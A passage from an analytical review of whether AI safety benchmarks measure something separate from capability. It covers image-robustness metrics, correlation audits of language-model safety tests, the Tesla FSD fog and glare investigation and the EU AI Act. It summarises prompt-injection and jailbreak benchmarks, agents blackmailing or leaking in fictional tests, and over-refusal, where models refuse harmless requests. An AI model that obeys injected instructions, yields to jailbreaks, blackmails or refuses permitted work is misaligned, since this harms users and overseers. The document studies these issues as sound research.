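| Hypothetical network | 90.0 | 81 | – |

ResNet-50 falls almost exactly on the lines, which predict an mCE of about 77 for it. Its actual mCE is 76.7. Hendrycks and Dietterich's conclusion that corruption robustness barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet therefore holds up on the probit scale. In that accuracy range, the bias on severe corruptions roughly cancels the bias on mild ones.

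At higher accuracy, the biases no longer cancel. ResNeXt-101's relative mCE of 80.1 is about 21 points better than the lines predict, so higher accuracy does not explain most of its improvement. But a 90% accurate network could get nearly the same score, 81, while staying on the lines. Relative mCE was a reasonable control for the networks of 2019, but it would overstate the robustness of much more accurate ones. This calculation assumes a slope of 1, uses errors averaged over five severities and relies on a single network, AlexNet, so it can reveal only large differences.

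Effective robustness avoids this problem by fitting the line to many models, but the score then depends on the fit. The line for ImageNet-A needs a bend, and a model trained on web images needs a standard test that suits its training data.

Effective robustness also depends partly on standard accuracy when researchers report it in percentage points. A model 0.25 above the example line on the probit scale has 9.8 points of effective robustness at 70% standard accuracy, but only 6.6 at 90%. Reporting the distance on the probit scale would remove this difference. Comparing models with equal standard accuracy also avoids it, because subtraction, division and effective robustness then all rank the models in the same order. Radford and colleagues made this kind of comparison with CLIP and ResNet-101.

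## How far the correlation test can be trusted

Ren and colleagues found, from correlations across 26 chat models, that around half of safety benchmarks track capability. That is a small sample for estimating a correlation, and people also disagree about what a high or low correlation implies about a benchmark. Several teams published audits in 2026 that help with both problems. Most of these audits used more models, and some analyzed individual questions.

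### Twenty-six models from eight developers

Ren and colleagues report each correlation as a single number. For a correlation $r$ across $n$ models, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r)\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

At $r=0.40$, the study's threshold for a low correlation, and $n=26$, the formula gives a range of 0.01 to 0.68. The table applies it to some of the study's results for chat models, written as decimals. The true intervals are a little wider because the formula slightly understates the uncertainty of rank correlations.

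| Benchmark | Capabilities correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.81 | 0.62 to 0.91 |
| AdvGLUE | 0.66 | 0.36 to 0.83 |
| Discrim-Eval | 0.33 | −0.06 to 0.64 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 | −0.12 to 0.61 |
| GCG jailbreaks | −0.28 | −0.60 to 0.12 |
| TAP jailbreaks | −0.43 | −0.70 to −0.05 |
| Sycophancy | −0.67 | −0.84 to −0.38 |

Eight benchmarks had correlations above 0.60. For six of them, the whole interval lies above 0.40, so chance is a poor explanation for the main finding. The other two, AdvGLUE and Chatbot Arena, had scores for fewer models.

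The low-correlation group is less certain. Of its nine benchmarks, only four (TAP, MACHIAVELLI, sycophancy and WMDP) have correlations clearly different from zero, all of them negative. For the GCG jailbreaks, the data cannot show whether more capable models resist better, worse or equally well. The true correlations for the two bias tests in the table could be 0.6, in which case they would belong in the same group as Chatbot Arena.

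The formula also assumes that the models are independent. But the 26 models come from only eight developers, and eight of the 26 are different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5. Models in a family share training data and methods, so one peculiarity of Qwen's training could affect almost a third of the pool. If each developer counted as a single observation, the interval for a correlation of 0.40 would run from −0.42 to 0.86, and TruthfulQA's from 0.25 to 0.96. The real uncertainty is between these figures and those in the table. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by recalculating their correlations on many random draws of whole model families instead of single models.

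A single model can also change the result. If one model moves from last place to first on a safety test and the others keep their order, the rank correlation can change by as much as $6/(n+1)$, which is 0.22 for 26 models and 0.60 for nine. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) checks for this by leaving out one model at a time when correlating a measure of harmful behaviour with model size and capability in three training environments. In one environment, the correlation with capability fell as low as 0.10 and depended heavily on the weakest model, a Qwen with half a billion parameters. Ren and colleagues' pool also includes a Qwen of that size, whose capabilities score is three points below the next lowest.

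A wide range of model sizes raises correlations, as it does for image classifiers. The 14 chat models with above-average capabilities scores vary only about 0.47 times as much in capability as the full pool. If $u$ is this ratio and the safety scores scatter around the trend as much as before, a correlation of $r$ in the full pool becomes

$$r'=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

in the smaller one. TruthfulQA's 0.81 would fall to about 0.55, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.84. The full range of sizes is the right one for judging whether larger models will solve a problem. Someone choosing between two leading models should expect capability to predict the safety score less well.

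### A correlation that fell from 0.85 to 0.16

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that correlations changed as they added models. In July 2026 they audited four safety benchmarks for *agents*, models that use tools to carry out tasks. In R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of agents at work and decides whether each is unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful multi-step tasks. The team ran the benchmarks' official code on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, and measured capability with questions from MMLU and GPQA.

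Specificity on R-Judge is the share of harmless records that a model correctly calls harmless. Its correlation with MMLU was 0.85 across the first nine models but 0.16 across twenty. The interval for the earlier figure, 0.43 to 0.97, does not include the later one, which suggests that the first nine models were not typical of the twenty.

The correlation between specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm also changed with the number of models. It was −0.64 for seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 for 18. A quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5. Even the result for 18 models is unstable, since leaving out one developer's models can move it as low as −0.22 or as high as 0.39.

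Ren and colleagues used more models than this, and their highest correlations are too strong to disappear so easily. But the audit is a good reason to treat any of their correlations between about −0.4 and 0.6 as provisional.

### Do tests that rise together measure the same thing?

Ren and colleagues describe some safety research as a case of the *jangle fallacy*, the belief that two things differ because they have different names. The opposite mistake is to assume that two scores measure one thing because they rise together. For example, children's height and vocabulary both increase with age, but height isn't a measure of vocabulary.

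A commenter made an argument of this kind under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the forum post where the team presented the study. More capable models tend to be newer, so their developers may have applied more safety research to them. Richer developers can also afford both more computation and more safety work. The correlations would then reflect how the industry has developed and be little evidence about the benchmarks themselves. The commenter predicted that WMDP's correlation would turn positive if developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their strongest models, even though its questions would stay the same. Someone could also deliberately lower a benchmark's correlation by picking models with a lot of safety training.

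One of the study's authors largely agreed, replying that the correlations are not causal, that they depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks, and that the team does not expect them all to last. The author defended them as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models grow, and recommended calculating them only among models trained with the same techniques, or even within one family. This would remove most differences between developers but make the estimates much less precise. Even Qwen1.5, the largest family in the pool, has only eight models, and with so few, a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a very wide range of true correlations.

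The study's results for base models are better evidence against part of the objection. These models have only learned to predict text, so safety training is unlikely to explain their scores, yet the scores still correlate with capabilities, at about 0.70 on ETHICS and TruthfulQA and 0.91 on QuALITY. The objection is stronger for tests of behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, because the results depend on choices each developer makes.

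Wang and colleagues' results support this distinction. They compared capability with resistance to jailbreaks and with avoidance of blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, using an expanded pool of about 40 models. Within single developers, the average correlations were 0.26 for jailbreaks and −0.14 for the fictional scenarios. Differences between developers accounted for more than half of the variation in jailbreak ranks that remained after adjusting for capability, and about a third in the fictional scenarios. So models with similar knowledge can behave differently depending on who made them. However, only six developers had enough models to calculate the correlations within developers, and the capability measure, a test of knowledge, may miss skills that matter to an agent.

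Desai and colleagues examined the same issue question by question. In September 2026 they published results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, such as reasoning or bias. They used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability that model $m$ gets question $j$ right is

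$$P(\text{right})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-b_j)}},$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $b_j$ is the question's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, the team fitted one ability per model and then two, one for each benchmark. If two abilities predict held-out answers no better than one, the benchmarks are probably measuring much the same thing. The team scored predictions from 0.5, which is chance, to 1, which is perfect.

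| Pair of benchmarks | Average improvement from using two abilities |
|---|---|
| Two tests of the same capability | 0.012 |
| An ethics test and a capability test | 0.012 |
| An unsafe-behaviour test and a capability test | 0.016 |
| Two tests of the same safety concept | 0.032 |
| A refusal test and an over-refusal test | 0.062 |

The ethics tests fit with capability tests as well as two tests of the same capability fit with each other. This confirms the 2024 result for ETHICS with a method that looks beyond overall scores. The unsafe-behaviour tests fit almost as well, but in the opposite direction, with more capable models doing worse on them. Desai and colleagues caution that general ability may dominate so many benchmarks that it hides smaller differences between them, and their method does not correct for this.

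They also found, in a joint analysis, that a shared score format was about twice as strong a predictor of agreement between two benchmarks as a shared concept. Benchmarks in which a language model judges free-form answers tended to cluster together, whatever their subject. This may explain part of the 2024 split. A program could check the answers in all twelve capability benchmarks, and also in ETHICS, QuALITY and the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Jailbreak tests need a judge to decide whether a reply is harmful. Score format cannot explain the whole split, because MT-Bench uses a judge model and still had a correlation of 0.79.

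Two audits concluded that the usual score on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, measures the wrong thing. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests. Its average correlation was 0.15 higher with the reasoning tests (interval 0.07 to 0.23). *BenchMIRT*, from the research institute Ai2, reached the same conclusion from a different pool of data, 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. Its analysis allowed each question to depend on several abilities and did not use labels for which benchmarks were meant to measure safety.

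The program found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning, and a repeat of the analysis found the same two. Scores on most jailbreak and harmful-content tests depended mainly on safety. BBQ and WMDP scores depended mainly on reasoning, and better reasoning went with a worse score on WMDP. These findings fit the 2024 results and strengthen the case that some safety benchmarks measure something separate from capability, which a low correlation cannot establish.

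### What a low correlation can hide

Noise in a safety test's scores lowers its correlation with capability. If a share $q$ of the variation in a safety score reflects real differences between models and the rest is noise, then

$$r_{\text{observed}}=\sqrt{q}\,\times r_{\text{true}},$$

provided the capabilities score itself has little noise. A test with a true correlation of 0.80 would show only 0.40 if three quarters of its variation were noise, which would bring it right to the threshold for a low correlation. Developers could not easily use such a test for safetywashing, since a bigger model would gain little on it. But nobody could use it to measure safety either.

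Some benchmarks barely distinguish between models because nearly every model passes them. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined HELM Safety, a leaderboard that averages five benchmarks into one score. Four of the five include harmful requests that a model should refuse. Across 81 models, the average pass rate on three of these four benchmarks was between 92% and 94%, which leaves little room for scores to vary with capability or anything else. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) also describes substantial ceiling effects in safety tests.

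Wang and colleagues measured how much of a correlation can be hidden when many models get a perfect score. They first tested jailbreaks with a single template, a role-playing prompt, and 11 of 22 models refused every request. After adjusting for capability, they found a correlation of 0.50 between scores on this test and safety on AgentHarm. When they averaged over three templates, no model had a perfect score and the correlation rose to 0.72. Some agreement is expected because the jailbreak test and AgentHarm both measure compliance with harmful requests. The agreement is still useful evidence of a tendency that knowledge does not explain, though the correlation's interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. AgentHarm scores could also reflect weakness rather than safety, since an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe.

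Other scores combine behaviors that don't necessarily go together. WildJailbreak contains harmful prompts, which a model should refuse, and harmless ones, which it should answer. Ai2 found that performance on the harmful prompts depended more on safety, while performance on the harmless ones depended more on reasoning. Averaging the two results could produce a moderate correlation with capability that isn't accurate for either kind of prompt.

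HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, has the same problem. Stewart and colleagues used different numbers of underlying tendencies to predict which requests a model will refuse. Their best version with one tendency had a prediction error of 0.322. Using three, one each for direct requests, requests with a longer context and requests for copyrighted text, reduced the error to 0.258. Ai2 also found that the copyright requests had much less to do with safety than the rest. Ren and colleagues took the requests for all three of their jailbreak tests from HarmBench, so their negative correlations are averages over different kinds of refusal.

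Even on one set of questions, the choice of score can decide the result. R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. Among Wang and colleagues' twenty models, F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, compared with 0.16 for specificity. F1 gives no direct credit for recognising harmless records. If a share $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

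$$F_1=\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.690 and beat five of the 21 models with valid results. Specificity has the reverse weakness, because a program that always answers "harmless" gets a perfect score. A benchmark designer who looks only for a low correlation with capabilities would choose specificity here, without learning whether the models can recognise danger.

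In the 2024 study, results differed just as much between the parts of HaluEval, which tests whether models can recognise invented content. Among chat models, the correlation was 0.89 for dialogues, 0.34 for summaries and 0.18 for answers to questions. Ren and colleagues conclude that such tests are generally prone to safetywashing, but most of this variation is not visible in the combined correlation of 0.57.

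### Safety tests that disagree with one another

Two benchmarks can both be unrelated to capability and still have little in common. In Desai and colleagues' data, tests of the same capability consistently ranked models similarly, but tests of refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection often had correlations near or below zero with other tests of the same concept. The pattern was similar for models released before and after October 2024. The team does not treat these weak or negative correlations as proof that the benchmarks are bad, because a concept such as bias may cover several things that vary separately.

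Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and two independent co-authors found some pattern in this disagreement. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected 192 models' answers to 5,255 questions from eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then looked for fewer than eight factors that could explain the results of the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

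Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness had a correlation of 0.01 with truthfulness, so the two were almost unrelated, but a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm. They acknowledge that they cannot clearly decide between two factors and three, and that the names only summarize which benchmarks go together. However, no single "safety ability" fits the data. This agrees with the 2024 study, whose accompanying forum post describes safety properties as "not a monolith".

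The factor analysis included no capability benchmarks, so it cannot show whether any of the factors actually measures capability. The truthfulness factor is the most likely to, since TruthfulQA is one of its two main benchmarks and tracked capability closely in 2024. Refusal strictness has a different problem. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and scores on two refusal benchmarks had correlations of −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on a test of answering harmless requests. A developer can therefore improve a refusal score by making a model refuse almost everything. The capabilities correlation would not detect this, because a model can refuse more without becoming more capable.

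The audits mostly support Ren and colleagues' findings on particular benchmarks, but they give less support to the simple division into high and low correlations. A benchmark with a low correlation may measure a separate safety property, a mixture of several, plain caution, or mostly noise, and only further tests can tell which.

### If a safety property rises with capability, does it still matter?

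Truthfulness would be valuable even if every larger model had more of it. The forum post does not deny this, since it argues only about where safety researchers should spend their effort. It adds that if AI systems come to do most AI research, safety may get only a small computing budget, which researchers should not waste on goals that amount to making models smarter.

The post also limits the argument in two ways that answer some critics. The argument applies only to benchmarks that researchers try to improve on, not to "diagnostic" ones that show whether a model has reached some level of ability. By that standard, it is reasonable to use WMDP to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, however closely it tracks capability. The second limit is that a high correlation may mean the benchmark has failed to capture the property people worry about. For example, a model might answer TruthfulQA's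 questions correctly and still deceive its users when it has a reason to.

Another commenter asked why the study discusses slope as well as correlation. With $s$ for standard deviation, the two are linked by

$$\text{slope}=r\times\frac{s_{\text{safety}}}{s_{\text{capability}}},$$

so slope adds only how much the safety scores vary. One of the authors agreed that it would be clearer to report that variation directly. When models of very different capability get nearly the same score, a method aimed at safety can stand out even if the correlation is high. The author added that this is usually true but not always, and that scores may also vary little for reasons that say nothing about a benchmark's quality.

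### Misuse in newer models, and who reports the correlations

The mildly negative correlations that Ren and colleagues found in 2024 between capability and jailbreak resistance do not seem to hold for newer models. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.08 among 21 models and 0.34 among 41, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.60 for the second figure. The difference between the two figures could be due to chance, and Wang and colleagues used different jailbreaks from Ren and colleagues. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, shows that the leading models of late 2026 withstand most attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons. Resistance to misuse probably now rises somewhat with capability, but the safeguards that each developer adds appear to matter more.

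Ren and colleagues recommended that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capabilities. There appears to be no count of how many do, but indirect evidence suggests that this is not yet normal practice. Desai and colleagues write that few benchmarks, if any, have been validated by comparison with tests of similar and different concepts. They also note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases, even though Ren and colleagues had warned about this benchmark in particular.

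Safety benchmarks often lack simpler safeguards too. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass rates, typically without confidence intervals. Only 72 state which risks they leave out.

So far, outside auditors have done more of this checking than the people who make the benchmarks. Computing time may be one reason, since a correlation requires results from dozens of models, and Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on high-end graphics processors to collect theirs. They have published all their answers and scores, so benchmark makers can now run a new test on some of the same 53 models and compare the results with those from existing capability and safety tests, which takes much less computing time.

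## Should corruption and natural adversarial robustness count as safety progress?

People who call a better score on ImageNet-C or ImageNet-A "safety progress" may mean any of four things:

- Systems in use will fail less often.
- Safety has improved by more than capability has.
- The problem needs its own researchers, because larger models will not solve it.
- The developer may advertise the score as a safety result.

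One result can support some of these claims and undermine others. ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes on corrupted pictures than AlexNet, so a camera system built on it should fail less often in bad weather. But its higher accuracy on clean pictures could explain the whole gain, so there is no sign that safety improved more than capability. The gain also came from ordinary work on image recognition, so it is a poor argument for hiring robustness researchers.

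### Failures in use

The case for counting robustness as safety starts with the harm that failures cause. If a car fails to recognise a pedestrian in fog, the pedestrian can get hurt whether or not such failures correlate with ImageNet accuracy.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software relies on cameras and drives a car under a human driver's supervision. On 28 November 2023, a Model Y using FSD hit and killed a 71-year-old woman on an Arizona highway. She had got out of her car to help direct traffic after an earlier accident in strong sun glare. In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began to examine how FSD performs in poor visibility, and it stepped up the investigation in March 2026. According to IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), a Chinese news report, NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, the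 system did not detect common road conditions that impaired its cameras and did not give drivers enough time to react.

The investigation covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal and another with an injury. Another Chinese report, 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), describes very similar conditions in the crashes, with glare, fog or airborne dust degrading the cameras. In July 2026, NHTSA had not yet decided whether to close the case or seek a recall. Tesla says it has updated its cameras and improved its software.

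Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because nobody has published how far those cars drove in poor visibility. NHTSA also suspects that limits in Tesla's own data led to under-reporting. Still, the conditions are close to those in ImageNet-C. Fog is one of the benchmark's 15 corruptions, and glare somewhat resembles its brightness changes.

A better ImageNet-C score would address only part of what went wrong. NHTSA's complaint is largely that the cars did not detect that their cameras were impaired, and mean corruption error (mCE) does not measure whether a system detects its own failures. Adding radar could also make a car safer in fog without changing its classifier's mCE. Tesla removed the forward radar from its Model 3 and Model Y in 2021, and NHTSA has demanded everything related to an internal Tesla document whose title translates as "radar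 saves us".

Hendrycks and Mazeika have a formula that helps to place the benchmark:

$$\text{Risk}=\text{Hazard}\times\text{Exposure}\times\text{Vulnerability}.$$

The multiplication signs stand loosely for any kind of interaction. Robustness research reduces vulnerability, while a car that turns off self-driving in thick fog reduces exposure. An ImageNet-C score doesn't measure how often a system meets each condition, and the invented example below shows how much that can matter.

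| Condition | Share of pictures in use (%) | Error of classifier A (%) | Error of classifier B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 97.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Fog | 2.0 | 40 | 60 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 60 | 40 |

Classifiers A and B both have a 50% error rate on a benchmark that weights fog and noise equally. In use, fog is twenty times as common as noise, so for every 1,000 pictures, A makes 8.6 mistakes on foggy or noisy ones and B makes 12.4, or 44% more. Overall accuracy also barely differs, at 89.4% for A and 89.0% for B. Yu and colleagues propose a similar correction for language models, which multiplies the rate of unsafe answers to each kind of request by how often users make it.

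Whether robustness counts as safety progress also depends on how much harm each mistake causes. ImageNet-C counts every wrong label equally, whether a classifier confuses two breeds of terrier or mistakes a lorry for a viaduct. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

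The scores are also far below what a safety engineer would want. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest counting *nines of reliability*. A system that succeeds with probability $p$ has

$$k=-\log_{10}(1-p)$$

nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. On motion-blurred pictures, AlexNet has 0.10 nines and ResNet-50 has 0.21. CLIP's 71.28% on ImageNet-A is 0.54. These figures do not translate directly into crash rates, since both tests are deliberately hard and a car sees each object in many successive frames. They do show that a large improvement on a benchmark can leave a system a long way from reliable.

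The argument for measuring robustness is even stronger in medical imaging. On the Camelyon17 tissue slides, standard accuracy did not show which models would fail at a new hospital, so a hospital needs to know a model's accuracy on its own slides. General corruption tests are a weak substitute, since ImageNet-C's corruptions do not include staining differences between laboratories.

Reducing errors per picture may also not reduce accidents. If a better classifier halves the error rate in fog and its users drive three times as far in fog, total errors rise by half. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss the related objection that safety work creates a false sense of security and leads companies to deploy systems earlier. They considered this less pressing in 2022, when many companies had no credible safety effort, but thought the field should watch for it.

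### What European law will require

The European Union requires robustness in some AI systems, whether or not robustness is distinct from capability. Under the AI Act, "high-risk" systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently for as long as they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 15* also requires them to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. A separate paragraph requires resilience against outsiders who try to exploit weaknesses, including through adversarial examples.

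Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, match these two paragraphs to two fields of machine learning research. The Act's "robustness" corresponds to unintentional distribution shift, and its "cybersecurity" to deliberate attacks. Tests like ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A therefore bear on the first requirement, and gradient-based attacks on the second. Nolte and colleagues also point out that the Act calls for accuracy figures for the specific groups of people a system will be used on, which a single average would not provide.

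Article 15 does not require robustness to improve faster than accuracy. A supplier may satisfy it with a more capable model, and may also rely on backup systems or fail-safe plans. The law therefore supports calling robustness a safety requirement in the sense of fewer failures, but it does not address whether a higher score is differential safety progress.

Suppliers do not have to comply with the high-risk rules yet, because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as biometrics and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where to relax individual requirements because product law already gives equal protection,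 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*.

The AI Act amends the EU's vehicle approval rules, as INNOQ's *Article 109* summarises, but for most purposes it does not apply directly to cars and other products regulated in the same way. According to the amending law's recitals on EUR-Lex, the separate laws for these products will "in due course" add requirements that correspond to the Act's. A maker of software that reads tissue slides may therefore have to meet Article 15 itself in 2028, while a car maker will have to meet the requirements eventually added to the vehicle rules.

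It is also unclear what an "appropriate level" will mean in practice, and suppliers have no official number for how accurate a classifier must be on blurred pictures. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and leaves the measurement to technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had by then published one of the standards for the Act, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

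### Safety gains beyond capability gains

To show that a method improves safety more than capability, researchers need to measure both. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend first measuring how much the method improves a safety metric, such as accuracy under attack, and then measuring its effect on indicators of general capability, such as ImageNet accuracy or Atari game scores. A method passes if it improves the balance between safety and capability.

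Hendrycks and Mazeika's worked example is anomaly detection, which means spotting inputs unlike the training data. Among ordinary ImageNet classifiers, the more accurate ones also detect anomalies better. A change that only raises accuracy moves a model along this trend, so it makes the model no safer than it would have become anyway. Some methods improve detection with little change in accuracy, and Hendrycks and Mazeika count these as safety progress.

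The table applies the two steps to the image robustness results from earlier sections. Positive numbers are improvements. The robustness column shows mCE for the first three rows and error on ImageNet-R, the set of artistic renditions, for the last row.

| Change | Fall in error on ordinary pictures (points) | Fall in robustness error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | 6.3 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
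| AugMix | 1.5 | 12.2 | 8.1 |
| Restyled pictures added to training | −3.3 | 7.3 | −2.2 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | −0.1 | 10.7 | −107 |

The larger network looks like general capability progress. All three training methods improve robustness by far more than accuracy explains, so corruption robustness can be differential progress when a method targets it. A higher ImageNet-A score alone is much weaker evidence of differential progress because it closely follows ImageNet accuracy.

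The last column also shows a flaw in framing the test as improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", as Hendrycks and Mazeika do. The ratio is negative for the two methods with no gain in ordinary accuracy, and it becomes very large when accuracy barely changes. The change in effective robustness avoids both problems.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also describe a stricter standard, under which a safety method should avoid raising general capability at all. AugMix improves robustness by more than the trend predicts, but it narrowly fails this standard because it also makes the network 1.5 points more accurate. Large-scale pretraining fails by a wide margin. Hendrycks and Mazeika list pretraining and self-supervised learning as capability advances that also happen to improve robustness.

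They object to such side effects because greater capability can also make misuse worse, as Ren and colleagues found with language models' knowledge of weapons. How much this counts against image robustness depends on the system. A classifier for lymph-node slides does not become dangerous by becoming more accurate, so a hospital has little reason to discount a robustness gain that came with higher accuracy. The objection is stronger for methods that also improve general-purpose models. Robustness itself can also be misused, since a camera that recognises people through fog is as useful on a military drone as in a car.

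Safety is even harder to separate from capability in autonomous driving. Ren and colleagues cite the argument that autonomous vehicles are still not widespread because they are not robust enough, so making them more robust makes them more capable. A car that cannot cope with rain is both less safe and less useful, and no ratio can separate safety from capability if the measure of capability includes driving in rain. The two-step test gives a clear answer for ImageNet-C only because researchers agree to treat accuracy on clean pictures as "capability" and accuracy on damaged ones as "safety".

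Hendrycks co-wrote the criticism in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* and *Safetywashing*, but he also helped create both image benchmarks, so he has no obvious interest in belittling ImageNet-A. In 2022, he and Mazeika still listed robustness as one of four areas of safety research, and described its purpose as withstanding adversaries, unusual situations and rare extreme events. They object to treating every increase in a robustness score as a contribution to that purpose.

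### Would larger models solve the problem anyway?

If ordinary progress will make classifiers robust, safety researchers can achieve more by working on other problems. This is the "bitter lesson" argument applied to images. Both benchmarks support it, since scores on each rose a great deal without training designed for the test.

Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest judging a research problem by how important, neglected and tractable it is. Recognising objects in fog is important and tractable, but car makers have commercial reasons to work on it. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that researchers are more likely to neglect rare events with very large consequences, which ImageNet-C does not cover.

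Ren and colleagues collect several arguments that robustness will not come with scale. Humans are intelligent and still fall for optical illusions. Attackers become more capable along with defenders, so a defender can improve constantly without becoming harder to beat. Future AI agents may also learn from networks that score their actions, and an agent that searches hard for a high score will find the places where the scoring network is wrong. All three arguments support research on attacks more than research on ImageNet-C, because corruptions such as weather don't adapt to the classifier. The fixed photographs in ImageNet-A don't adapt either.

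The opposing argument is that tiny changes to pixels would not fool a superintelligent system. That may well be true of some system in the distant future, but it is little help to someone who has to decide whether today's cars may drive themselves through dust.

Data alone has not yet removed such failures. Tesla can learn from a fleet of millions of cars, but NHTSA still identified crashes in ordinary glare and fog, though some involved older software. General-purpose models have also done poorly on satellite images and tissue slides, which shows that progress on web pictures does not always carry over to specialised fields, although newer models may do better.

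Hendrycks and Mazeika give one reason to start early even on problems that may shrink later. They cite an estimate, from a report for the US Department of Defense, that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development, when changes are easy to make. Most of those decisions have already been made for standard image classifiers, which companies have used for a decade. The argument applies better to newer kinds of systems, such as robots that use general-purpose models to see.

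The strongest candidates for dedicated work are thus conditions that are rare in training data, shifts such as a new hospital's slides, and the ability to notice a failure and warn someone. Few safety benchmarks cover these subjects. Yu and colleagues placed only five of their 210 safety benchmarks in a category for well-documented problems that safety tests often omit, which includes distribution shift, the detection of unfamiliar inputs and harm to vulnerable groups. They argue that distribution shift should be recognised as a safety concern. Their example is CARNOVEL, a test of self-driving software in unfamiliar scenes, where failure to generalise is treated as a danger to people. Their count covers only safety benchmarks, so it does not show how often makers of vision models still report ImageNet-A or ImageNet-C scores as evidence of safety.

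### Competence that generalises and goals that generalise

ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A test whether a model keeps a skill when conditions change. Many researchers concerned about advanced AI worry more about *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system remains competent in new conditions but pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

Suppose developers train a cleaning robot in offices where every small object on the floor is litter. The robot may learn to remove litter, as they intended, or to remove every small object from the floor. Both goals lead to the same behaviour during training. In a new office, somebody has dropped a hearing aid. A robot with the unintended goal will pick it up carefully and throw it away. A robot with the intended goal could also throw the hearing aid away if it mistook it for a sweet wrapper in dim light, but that would be a failure of competence.

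Better vision would help the robot that mistook the hearing aid for a wrapper, but the other robot would do more harm because it would find more hearing aids. So more robust perception improves safety only if the system uses it for the right purpose.

A classifier does not choose between actions, so neither ImageNet-A nor ImageNet-C can show directly whether a system's goals generalise. The nearest parallel is a classifier that has learned to identify cows by the grass around them. Even if it recognises grass perfectly in any weather, it will mislabel a cow on a beach. In a sense, its competence has generalised, but it learned the wrong target in training. ImageNet-A contains some images that expose this kind of error, but ImageNet-C is not designed to do so.

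A classifier can mislabel a picture because it learned a wrong rule or because it lacks skill, and both kinds of error lower its accuracy score. The pattern of errors is more informative. If a classifier is given 100 pictures of cows on sand and labels 80 of them as camels, it has probably learned to go by the background. If its wrong answers are scattered over dozens of classes, it probably cannot make out the animal. Even a clear result would only show what rule the classifier uses to label pictures, which is weak evidence about what an agent would do with real choices.

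Ren and colleagues are wary of this distinction. They list it among "dubious intuitive arguments", as a reason people give for working on alignment even if alignment scores rise with capability. The argument is that competence may carry over to new situations better than goals do, so good alignment in familiar situations is not enough. They reply that a verbal distinction can make two things sound separate when the available tests measure only one. Their examples are MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, where scores rise with capability. They therefore tell readers never to rely on such intuitive distinctions, especially without testing them.

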